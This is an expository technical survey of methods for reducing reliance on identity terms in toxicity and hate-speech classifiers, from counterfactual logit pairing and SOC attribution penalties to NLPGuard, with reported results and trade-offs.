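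To test the result, they filled templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]" with each identity term, which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Only the identity term varies within a template, so differences in error rates between terms cannot come from the topic. They then added up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. A control version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages added scored 77.7, so the improvement came from the identity terms in the new text and not from having more text.

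Each term can add at most 1 to the total for a single network, so the totals must combine the ten networks trained for each version. On that reading, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the change and 10 points after it. Adding text took little effort and barely changed the AUC on ordinary comments, which went from 0.960 to 0.959, but most of the variation between identity terms remained.

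### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg and colleagues compared scores instead of error rates. Their baseline network scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. They proposed a criterion called counterfactual token fairness, which limits such differences. Let f(x) be the toxicity score of a text *x*, and let Φ(x) be the set of texts that result from swapping an identity term in *x* for another one on a fixed list. A classifier meets the criterion, with tolerance ε, if

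|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

One bad pair is enough to violate this condition, so for comparing classifiers they used an average, the counterfactual token fairness gap:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

The baseline scores "Some people are Jewish" at 0.28 and "Some people are Muslim" at 0.46. If the list held only "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim", the gap for "Some people are gay" would be the average difference between its score and the other three, which is the mean of 0.96, 0.70 and 0.52, or 0.73. The gap for a dataset is the mean gap over all texts that contain a listed term.

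Swaps can reveal problems that error rates miss. But the formula does not include the correct label, so a classifier that scored every comment at 0.6 would have a perfect gap of zero. The formula also compares identity terms only with one another. If a classifier scored all identity terms as equally toxic, the gap would be zero even if "Some people are gay" scored far above "Some people are tall".

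### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Blindness, the simplest of the three methods, replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. The network's input then shows that a comment names some group but not which one, so swapping one listed term for another cannot change the score. Swaps that also require changing other words can still change it. For example, turning "Christians go to church" into an equivalent sentence about Jews also requires changing "church" to "temple", and the placeholder does not hide that word.

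Counterfactual data augmentation keeps the identity terms in the training comments and adds copies of the comments with those terms swapped and the labels unchanged. "Gay" and "straight" then appear in the same sentences with the same labels in the training data.

In counterfactual logit pairing, the training loss itself includes a penalty for reacting to a swap. A logit is the network's raw output g(x), which can be any number. The sigmoid function σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The loss is

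Σₓ J(f(x), y) + λ Σₓ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J is the ordinary loss for predicting the label *y*, E is the average over randomly chosen swaps x′, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, Garg and colleagues drew one random swap per comment during training.

For the sentences about gay and straight people, scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. The ordinary loss for scoring the harmless sentence about gay people at 0.98 is 3.9. With λ = 0.05, the penalty for the pair is only 0.4, so the ordinary loss dominates training. With λ = 5, the penalty is 39, and training pushes much harder to equalise the two scores than to get either of them right. Augmentation has no such penalty, so it discourages a difference between the two scores only to the extent that one of them is wrong.

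### What the methods achieved

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, which detect patterns in short runs of adjacent words, on 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments. They took 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues' work. Of the 47 single words, they used 35 in training and held out 12 to test whether the benefits extended to words outside the training list. They used the three two-word terms only for evaluation. Each result is an average over ten networks.

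The researchers measured AUC on Wikipedia comments and fairness on a private set of comments from another internet forum, where identity terms were more common. They calculated the swap gap only on comments of up to ten words, because substitutions are more likely to make sense in short texts. The table shows the swap gap for harmless comments, along with the average difference between pairs of identity terms in the true negative rate (the share of harmless comments that the classifier classifies as harmless) and in the true positive rate.

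| Method | Swap gap, 35 training terms | Swap gap, 12 held-out terms | True negative rate gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

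Blindness and strong pairing almost eliminated the effect of swapping the 35 training terms, while augmentation reduced it by less than a tenth. On a separate set of harmless template sentences, augmentation increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

None of the methods helped much with the held-out terms. Blindness cannot help with a word not on its list, and even the strongest pairing reduced their gap only from 0.091 to 0.076. The networks had mostly learned to treat 35 particular words alike rather than learning a general rule about words for groups.

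The AUC on Wikipedia comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but few of those comments contain identity terms, so it reveals little about how the methods handle them. On forum comments that contained the training terms, the methods that reduced the swap gap correctly classified more harmless comments as non-toxic but caught fewer toxic ones, at a threshold of 0.5. Blindness and strong pairing also halved the true negative rate gap but widened the true positive rate gap by more than a third. Only the weakest pairing, with λ = 0.05, narrowed all the gaps in the table, and it left half of the original swap gap.

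Individual sentence scores explain some of these numbers. Each column below completes the sentence "Some people are …" with a different word. "Christian" was one of the held-out terms.

| Method | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
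| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness gives the sentences about gay and straight people the same score, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. That filter would wrongly remove four of the five sentences in the table, compared with one at baseline. The placeholder on its own has a toxicity score of 0.54, presumably because comments that name a group are more often toxic than other comments, and blindness does not stop the network from using that correlation. Strong pairing gave all five sentences a score of about 0.14, which is lower than the baseline for three of them but higher for the ones about straight people and Christians. Single identity words scored 0.12 on average. Neither blindness nor the pairing penalty requires the shared score to be low, and Garg and colleagues do not explain why strong pairing produced a low one.

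An incomplete word list can widen the gap between two groups' scores, as the "Christian" column shows. At baseline, the sentence about Jewish people scored 0.24 higher than the one about Christians. With blindness, which covered "Jewish" but not "Christian", the difference grew to 0.45.

### When the identity term should matter

All three methods assume that a swap leaves the correct label unchanged. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for swaps that break this assumption. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that must give them the same score will either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. Comments that rely on a stereotype about one group have the same problem. Requiring equal scores in these cases can hurt the more vulnerable group.

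Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric swaps to be rarer when the original comment is harmless. If a stereotype makes a sentence toxic only when it names one group, most versions of the sentence are harmless, but people are most likely to write the toxic one. The researchers therefore focused on the swap gap for harmless comments. They note exceptions, such as a harmless comment about "black power", which may well become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power".

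They also trained a version of pairing that applied the penalty only to harmless comments, so that the network could still distinguish between groups in toxic ones. This did not work. On toxic comments, ordinary pairing with λ = 1 reduced the swap gap from 0.241 at baseline to 0.010, and the restricted version still reduced it to 0.029. The network stores one vector for each word and uses it in every comment, so a penalty on harmless comments changes the word everywhere. With λ = 5, both versions left the network nearly unable to distinguish between groups. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of two identity terms (1 means that they point in the same direction) rose from 0.25 at baseline to 0.87 with ordinary pairing and 0.81 with the restricted version.

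Garg and colleagues examined disagreements between the baseline and the model with the strongest pairing on comments with identity terms. The paired model missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that their toxicity depended on which group they named. The paired model also caught 20 toxic comments that the baseline had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

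The network missed the 27 comments because it ignores which group a comment names. The other 56 are harder to interpret. Their toxicity did not depend on which group they named, so the baseline had probably caught some of them partly for a bad reason, because the identity term raised the score just enough to pass 0.5. A lower threshold might recover comments like these, but it would not make the network distinguish between groups again.

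### Choosing which swaps to equalise

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried to exclude asymmetric swaps one by one. In a post demanding that Mexicans go back to their countries, replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" preserves the attack, while replacing it with "women" produces nonsense. The team used the language model GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each version and applied the pairing penalty only to swaps at least as probable as the original.

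They fine-tuned BERT classifiers on posts from Gab, a far-right social network, and from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Here, hiding the identity terms reduced F1 from 73.3 to 71.2 on the Gab posts and from 78.5 to 70.9 on the Stormfront posts, which makes sense because hate speech is by definition an attack on a group. Garg and colleagues' restriction to harmless comments gave F1 scores of 70.0 and 77.6, while the probability filter gave 73.3 and 82.0. The filter also more than halved the differences between swapped versions of template sentences.

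The filter relies on GPT-2's stereotypes to determine which groups are interchangeable in a sentence, and the evidence that this works well is weak. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues themselves chose which of two swaps better preserved a post, their choices matched the filter's 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It also transferred poorly to Dutch. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, used the same filter to create extra training data, and the filter let through a version of "coming out as female" that replaced "female" with "young". A hand-built dictionary of groups produced fewer grammatical errors but turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". They also had a large language model write swaps, with and without a fixed list of terms.

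All four augmented classifiers showed the same trade-off that Garg and colleagues had found. Recall on offensive posts fell from 0.91 to about 0.80, while recall on acceptable posts rose from 0.72 to between 0.81 and 0.84. Overall accuracy rose from 0.75 to between 0.77 and 0.79, even though the classifiers missed about twice as many offensive posts.

### Fair toxicity training in 2026

Recent work mostly changes how much each group counts in training, extending Dixon and colleagues' idea of rebalancing the data. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites. One version gave more weight to rare combinations of group and label. Another, Group DRO, kept shifting weight during training towards whichever group had the highest loss.

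Reweighting and Group DRO both made the classifier better at scoring harmless comments about identity groups below toxic comments that named no group. When the harmless comment was about gay people, the probability of ranking such a pair correctly rose from 0.80 with the ordinary classifier to 0.92 with reweighting and 0.90 with Group DRO. But both methods made it harder to tell toxic comments about groups from harmless comments about other things. When the toxic comment mentioned white people, the probability of ranking the pair correctly fell from 0.95 to 0.83 with reweighting and 0.86 with Group DRO.

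Surana also found a harm that neither rankings nor average swap gaps would reveal. The ordinary classifier gave no harmless comment about gay people a score above 0.99, while the reweighted one did so for 4.3% of them. This is only about four comments, because the test set had just 129 mentioning gay people, but the same thing happened with comments about white people and Muslims. The score for the harmless comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A website that automatically removes only comments scoring above 0.99 would have left all these comments up with the ordinary classifier and deleted some of them with the reweighted one. Surana did not run identity swaps, so the experiment does not show how much either method reduced reliance on identity words.

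In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether toxicity classifiers rely on identity terms and other potentially misleading patterns. A language model proposed candidate patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a comment contains it. Ten patterns remained after statistical filtering, six of which included identity terms. Another model then rewrote comments to remove the patterns while keeping the meaning, and they measured how far the toxicity score fell. Both BERT and its successor RoBERTa depended on all ten patterns. The rewrites often removed several patterns at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit for any single pattern.

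They then retrained only the output layer, using equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without each pattern. They evaluated the classifier by its accuracy on the worst-performing of 16 groups, each combining one of eight identities with one of the two labels.

| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

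For BERT, overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa started lower than BERT even though it is generally the stronger model, so better pre-training had not solved the problem. The worst group initially was toxic comments mentioning Christians. Relying on identity terms can therefore also make a classifier miss abuse, if it has learned to associate a group with harmless text.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a correction that trains the main classifier alongside a simpler one given only the misleading patterns. It led to almost exactly the same trade-off as in 2018. For BERT, they compared the nine patterns that also passed a stricter test, which removed one pattern at a time, with lists from three simpler search methods. With the nine patterns, the corrected classifier was more accurate on harmless comments for all eight identities, by up to 6.1 percentage points, but less accurate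 on toxic comments for all eight, by up to 5.9 points. Averaged over the 16 groups, the classifiers' accuracy differed by less than a point.

The problem also persisted in Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the classifier, and cites later findings that it disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. These findings suggest that it still relied on identity terms. Outsiders cannot establish the cause, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the data or what instructions they followed, and it retrained the model without publishing version numbers.

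According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will end on 31 December 2026. Some of this work is moving to large language models, and researchers now run identity swaps on those too, as in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026). But Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was built with data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Detoxify's developers warn of bias against "already vulnerable minority groups".

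## Penalising the weight of group names in hate speech classifiers

In explanation regularisation, the developer computes during training how much each word contributes to the classifier's score (its attribution) and adds a penalty whenever an identity term has a large attribution. Blindness and logit pairing, by contrast, make a classifier score "gay" and "straight" alike but do not require the shared score to be low.

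### Target attributions for identity terms

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, applied this idea to toxicity. Their loss is

L = L′ + λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here L′ is the ordinary loss for predicting the label, aᵢ is the Integrated Gradients attribution of the *i*-th word, tᵢ is the target attribution the developer chooses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target is 0 for identity terms and equals the actual attribution for all other words, so only identity terms can add to the penalty.

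A convolutional network trained on 95,692 Wikipedia comments without the penalty gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the scores were 0.141 and 0.144. The penalty also raised F1 on ordinary comments slightly, from 0.728 to 0.752, whereas replacing identity terms with a placeholder lowered F1 to 0.607 and AUC from 0.948 to 0.904. Garg and colleagues saw no such drop when they used placeholders on Wikipedia comments, so this comparison may overstate the penalty's advantage.

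Training took 30 minutes instead of one because Integrated Gradients computed gradients at 50 points for every comment. With ten points, training took six minutes.

Liu and Avci acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that the penalty applies to a name's attribution in the actual comment even if the commenter uses the name as an insult. A network trained this way learns to give "gay" no weight in "That's so gay" either.

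### Sampling and Occlusion

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, wanted a penalty that still lets the classifier take context into account. They started with a fine-tuned BERT classifier that flagged both a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans and a post calling black people backward. Both contain the word "black", but only the post is hateful.

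They based the penalty on Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), an attribution method from Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. Plain occlusion measures what a word does in one particular sentence, so the result depends on its neighbours. In the phrase "not interesting", for example, deleting "interesting" makes the text less negative, so occlusion treats "interesting" as a negative word. SOC averages over many possible neighbours instead. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", it works as follows:

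1. Hide the words within a set distance of "very".
2. Have a language model fill the gaps with plausible words, several times over.
3. For each version, compare the classifier's output with "very" present and with "very" masked.
4. Average the differences.

As a formula, the importance of a word *w* is

φ(w) = E[s(x̃) − s(x̃ without w)]

where x̃ is the text with resampled neighbours and E is the average over the samples. For hate speech, s is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". The same procedure works for phrases.

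Jin and colleagues compared the word scores that SOC and plain occlusion gave for a BERT sentiment classifier with the weights of a simple linear model. The correlation was 0.63 for SOC and 0.22 for plain occlusion. This suggests that SOC captures a word's general tendency better, although the linear model's weights are only a stand-in for what BERT does.

The penalised loss of Kennedy and colleagues is

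L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

where the sum covers every word in the text that is on a fixed list of group names, and α sets the strength.

A name whose average importance is zero can still affect the score in combination with other words. Suppose "Muslims" adds 1.8 to the raw score next to hostile words and subtracts 0.2 elsewhere, and 10% of the sampled neighbours are hostile. The average is 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0, so there is no penalty, yet the name still adds 1.8 to the score of a hostile post. A penalty on plain occlusion would be 1.8², or 3.24, for the same post.

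In practice the separation is imperfect. To save time, Kennedy and colleagues drew only five samples per word during training. The average of five samples varies around the true average, and squaring turns this variation into a small penalty (about 0.07 in the example) even when the true average is zero. They also resampled only nearby words, so hostile language further away still affects φ. Each pass through the training data took about 20 minutes, compared with 5 for plain BERT.

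### Results on Gab posts and news articles

They trained one classifier on 24,353 posts from Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful, and another on 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, of which 1,059 were hateful. To choose the group names, they fitted a linear classifier to the Gab posts and picked 25 identity words from those with the highest weights, including "muslim", "jew", "white", "women" and "homosexual". For Stormfront, they used the ten of these words that also ranked high there.

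Besides ordinary test posts, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 names in roughly equal numbers. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, apart from quotations, so accuracy on this set is the share of articles that the classifier does not flag. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 100%, so the news result means little without the F1 score on Gab.

The table shows averages over ten training runs on Gab, in per cent, with standard deviations for the last two columns. Word removal deletes the 25 names in both training and testing.

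| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Word removal | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
| Plain occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| Weak SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
| Strong SOC penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

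Word removal more than halves the share of news articles flagged, from 22% to 10%, but it misses more hate speech because the classifier can no longer detect whom a post attacks. The strong SOC penalty reduces flagging of news articles equally well, and its F1 is 3.2 points higher. This is the best evidence that the penalty preserves some useful information about group names.

The weak penalty has the highest F1, but the runs vary so much that its 1.6-point lead over plain BERT could well be chance. Its gain in accuracy on the news is less likely to be chance, but that gain is less than half as large as the strong penalty's, and the model still flags one in six harmless articles.

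The Gab test set has 372 hateful posts and 1,214 others. Judging by the average scores, including precision, plain BERT wrongly flagged about 107 posts and the strongly penalised classifier about 143. The strong penalty therefore reduced false alarms on news articles but increased them on Gab. It is also unclear how much of the improvement on the news comes from less reliance on group names, because the researchers had no comparison set of articles without those names and ran no identity swaps.

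Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the penalised classifier learns more general signs of hate, such as dehumanising language. In their ranking of words by average SOC importance, "muslim" fell 1,855 places and "jews" 773, while "poisoned", "rotting" and "traitor" rose into the top 20, but so did "stayed" and "alive". A classifier that had learned more general signs of hate should also do better on another site. When they tested the Gab classifiers on Stormfront, F1 fell from 42.8 with plain BERT to 41.9 with the weak penalty and 39.2 with the strong one. When they tested the Stormfront classifiers on Gab, F1 rose from 53.8 to 55.8 and 56.8, but plain BERT's results varied by 5.5 points between runs.

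The penalty made less difference to the classifiers trained on Stormfront. Of 5,000 news articles covering the ten names, plain BERT already left 92.3% unflagged. The strong penalty raised this to 95.4%, while F1 stayed at about 55. Removing the names hardly changed either number, so this classifier probably relied on them less in the first place.

### Later attempts to repeat the results

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran most of these experiments using the original code and data.

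| Training data and classifier | F1, original | F1, repeat | News accuracy, original | News accuracy, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, plain BERT | 67.9 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| Gab, word removal | 63.4 | 57.8 | 89.8 | 84.4 |
| Gab, weak SOC penalty | 69.5 | 64.2 | 83.2 | 74.6 |
| Stormfront, plain BERT | 55.4 | 56.5 | 92.3 | 91.9 |
| Stormfront, word removal | 54.6 | 55.9 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| Stormfront, strong SOC penalty | 55.0 | 56.9 | 95.4 | 90.9 |

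On Gab, all the scores were lower than in the original, but the pattern was the same. The weak penalty had the highest F1, and its score on the news was between those of plain BERT and word removal. On Stormfront, the benefit on the news disappeared. The repeat did not test the strong penalty on Gab, which had produced the largest improvement in the original.

Purohit and colleagues say they could not confirm one claim, that the penalty's main advantage over word removal on Gab is higher recall, but their own results support it. Recall was 66.2% with the weak penalty and 56.0% with word removal, a slightly wider gap than in the original. They seem to have rejected the claim because their absolute scores were lower. They also did not have time to repeat the runs with the SOC penalty as often as they wanted, so small differences mean little.

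They also tested on Twitter posts, where F1 was 51.6 with plain BERT, 49.4 with group names removed and 66.4 with the strong penalty. The gain of about 15 points over plain BERT is far larger than any in the original study. Ignoring group names cannot explain it, since removing them lowered F1, and the report offers no other explanation.

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, who included some of the original team, tried a plain occlusion penalty with RoBERTa. On Gab, the penalty raised news accuracy from 72.1% to 81.2% but lowered F1 from 49.6 to 43.4. It had no advantage there over setting the names' word vectors to zero before fine-tuning, a crude form of word removal that gave almost the same result (83.2% and 43.8). The penalty did better on Stormfront, where it raised news accuracy from 73.1% to 83.7% and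 lowered F1 by 2.2 points. Zeroing the vectors lowered F1 by 3.8 points and did not improve news accuracy.

The same experiments showed that a classifier can keep part of the benefit after further fine-tuning without the penalty. When the team fine-tuned RoBERTa on Gab with the penalty, then on Stormfront without it, news accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 77.0% with no penalty at either stage. They also report that the penalty was "not effective for gender bias", which they studied in occupation classification and in working out whom a pronoun refers to.

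### Dropping features and averaging the models

Attributions can also be used to decide which features to remove. *LimeOut*, a method by Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020), was designed for tabular data such as loan applications. It uses LIME, which, like Kernel SHAP, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. LimeOut combines these over a varied sample of inputs, and the classifier counts as unfair if any sensitive feature is among the ten most important.

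If *n* sensitive features are in the top ten, LimeOut trains n + 1 new classifiers. Each of the first *n* omits one of these features, and the last omits all of them. The final probability for a class C is the plain average:

P(x ∈ C) = (P₁(x ∈ C) + … + Pₙ₊₁(x ∈ C)) / (n + 1)

The averaging is meant to protect accuracy. On census data for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, a logistic regression was 82.7% accurate, and race, sex and marital status were among the ten features that contributed most to its predictions. Dropping all three reduced accuracy to 82.0%, while the averaged model reached 84.2%. In the averaged model, the contribution of sex fell from 1.80 to 0.48, and race and marital status left the top ten. With a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, the contribution of sex also fell, but the contribution of "relationship" nearly doubled, from 0.22 to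 0.41. This feature has values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex, so it may have partly replaced the explicit feature.

Averaging also keeps much of the reliance it is supposed to remove. Each sensitive feature is missing from only two of the n + 1 classifiers, the one that omits only that feature and the one that omits all n. With three sensitive features, half of the classifiers still use any given one. With a list of 25 group names, 24 of the 26 classifiers would.

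Alves, Amblard and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data* when they adapted the method to text, where dropping a feature means deleting a word wherever it occurs. The method worked less well with seven words than with three, so they dropped words in groups. Eight words in three groups require only four classifiers, and each word is missing from two of them.

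Alves and colleagues tested this on tweets labelled offensive or not, using simple classifiers that count words. Measured with LIME, the contributions of the chosen words fell by about half, as expected from the averaging. In one logistic regression, for example, the contribution of "white" fell from 0.178 to 0.096. The SHAP results were less consistent, with one variant of a racial slur moving up the ranking in every classifier even though its contribution fell. For text, they report only ranks and contributions, not accuracy or false positives, so it is unknown whether the averaged classifiers wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets. Six of the eight words were variants of a racial slur. Those words are often good evidence that a tweet is offensive, though the researchers note that close friends may use them without offence.

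### Groups missing from the list

In all these methods, a person decides in advance which words to target. Kennedy and colleagues took their group names from the words that mattered most in the Gab data, so a group that Gab users rarely mention would not be on the list. Their news test cannot reveal this weakness, because they selected the articles using the same names. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, equalising the scores of 35 identity terms did little for 12 held-out terms, which gives reason for concern.

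The SOC penalty may also affect words related to the ones it covers. "Mosques" was not on the list of penalised words but fell 260 places in the ranking of important words, while "mexican", which was on the list, fell 51. However, "mosques" is closely connected to "muslim" and "islam", which were both on the list.

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested an incomplete list directly. They trained BERT to detect misogyny in English and evaluated it on template sentences containing 12 words for women, half of them hateful. They also proposed a penalty that needs no list. In each of BERT's layers, attention weights that add up to 1 set how much each word in the text contributes to a given word's new vector. The spread of the weights aⱼ for one word is their entropy:

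H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

H is low when a word draws mainly on itself and high when it draws evenly on the whole sentence. The new loss is L = L′ − α Σ H̄, where H̄ is the average entropy in a layer and the sum runs over all layers. This loss rewards the model for using more context for every word.

The table shows the AUC on the template sentences, calculated separately for each word for women and then averaged, and the weighted F1 on the ordinary test set. Both are in per cent.

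| Classifier | AUC on templates | F1 on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| SOC penalty, full list | 78.1 | 57.4 |
| SOC penalty, identity terms missing from the list | 68.6 | 51.1 |
| Attention penalty, no list | 80.1 | 70.9 |

When identity terms were missing from the list, the SOC penalty did slightly worse on the templates than no penalty. Even with the full list, it lowered F1 on ordinary texts by 12 points, much more than on Gab or Stormfront. On a third dataset, of English tweets about many groups, the SOC penalty reduced the AUC on templates from 69.4 to 56.2, while the attention penalty raised it to 74.3. In Italian, no version did better than chance on the templates.

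The attention penalty treats "women" and a swear word alike, although only "women" is a poor reason to flag a text. It also acts on how BERT mixes information between words, not on how much each word changes the output. But Attanasio and colleagues point out that attention entropy can help a developer find words to examine. Averaging each word's entropy over a set of texts shows which words the model processes with the least context, and these may include identity terms that nobody thought to list.

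## NLPGuard: finding and removing protected words in toxicity training data

A fixed word list leaves out any group that nobody thought to include, and a penalty without a list gives the developer no control over which words it affects. Greco and colleagues designed NLPGuard to avoid both problems by deriving the list from the classifier. The procedure finds the words that most influence the classifier, picks out the ones that refer to protected attributes, and edits the training data so that a new classifier learns less from them. The developer then trains the new classifier without changing the model or the loss.

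NLPGuard needs the existing classifier, its training data and a collection of texts to run the classifier on. These texts don't need labels, so a website could use the comments it receives every day.

### Finding the protected words

NLPGuard's first component, the Explainer, ranks words by their average attribution in the texts that the classifier flags. Summing the attributions instead would favour common words. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) points out that attributions are noisy, and that a word like "the" occurs often enough for the noise alone to produce a high total. The weighting in *TopEx* (2023) lets the analyst choose between a sum and a score that ignores frequency.

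The Identifier then labels each of the top 400 words with one of the nine protected characteristics in the UK's Equality Act 2010, or "none". The characteristics are age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, pregnancy or maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Either crowdworkers or a language model can do the labelling. Greco and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They gave it definitions of the nine categories and asked it, one word at a time, for a category, a reliability score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. GPT-3.5 assigned "homosexual" to sexual orientation with a score of 100, and "headscarf" to religion or belief with a score of 90. A typical list of identity terms would not include "headscarf", because it is a proxy for a group rather than the group's name.

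An earlier method shows why the labelling step is useful. Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, searched automatically for misleading words in two ways. One picks frequent words that occur in more hateful than neutral training texts. The other runs the classifier on single words and picks those with the highest hate scores. On Wikipedia comments, the searches found "nerd", "donkey", "kitten" and "snake", but hardly any identity terms. Such words may well mislead a classifier, but they have nothing to do with discrimination.

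### Five ways to edit a training comment

The last component, the Moderator, edits the training comments that contain the protected words. Greco and colleagues tried five edits. The table shows each edit applied to an invented comment labeled "toxic": "Only a gay idiot would write this."

| Edit | What the training data contains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | Nothing |
| Delete the word | "Only a idiot would write this." |
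| Replace it with one similar word | "Only a lesbian idiot would write this." |
| Add variants | The original, plus copies with "lesbian", "homosexual", "bisexual" and other similar words |
| Replace it with a broader term | "Only a person idiot would write this." |

Every remaining version is still labeled "toxic". Deleting the sentence removes the whole training comment, so the classifier no longer sees "gay" in either toxic or harmless comments. Deleting only the word keeps the rest of the comment, and here the label still fits because the comment contains "idiot".

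To find similar words, the Moderator uses GloVe, a published set of word vectors, and takes the five words whose vectors point in the most similar directions. People use these words in similar contexts, so the five closest words to one group's name often include names of other groups. Replacing "gay" with "lesbian" can therefore move the association with toxicity to another identity term. To find broader terms, the Moderator uses WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning and lists "colour", for example, as a broader term for "red".

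Greco and colleagues took the replacement edits from Badjatiya and colleagues, whose results with them were mixed. Badjatiya and colleagues tested a classifier on template sentences, calculated the AUC for each identity term, and added up the absolute differences from the overall AUC. Replacing identity terms with similar words raised this total from 2.79 to 3.48, so the classifier's performance varied more between terms. But the same edit reduced another measure of bias, the average amount by which an identity term on its own scored above 0.5, from 0.014 to 0.002. Replacing identity terms with broader terms lowered the total by between 0.1% and 41%, depending on how far up WordNet's hierarchy the search for a replacement began. The best total, 0.63, came from replacing a word's vector with the average of that vector and those of its nearest neighbours, a method that NLPGuard does not include.

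Greco and colleagues have released NLPGuard as a software package, but its broader-term edit and SHAP support are still unfinished. According to NLPGuard's *Moderator API Documentation*, the software edits training texts of every class by default, but developers can restrict the edits to the class in which a word was influential. This restriction would be risky for toxicity because, if "gay" were removed only from toxic comments, it would remain only in harmless ones, and the new classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign of harmlessness.

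### Tests of the Explainer

Greco and colleagues tested NLPGuard on the "original" version of Detoxify, a BERT classifier that the company Unitary had fine-tuned on Wikipedia comments. Unitary's *toxic bert* also lists an "unbiased" version, based on data from a later competition about unintended bias. Greco and colleagues did not test that version, so they started with a classifier whose training had not addressed unintended bias.

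The original version flagged 36,148 of the 153,164 comments in the test set. The researchers ranked the words in these comments with both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, then deleted the top-ranked words from the test comments and measured how far F1 fell. F1 fell steeply over the first 250 words with both methods, and faster with Integrated Gradients. By 400 words the two methods had about the same effect, and their top-400 lists shared 77% of their words.

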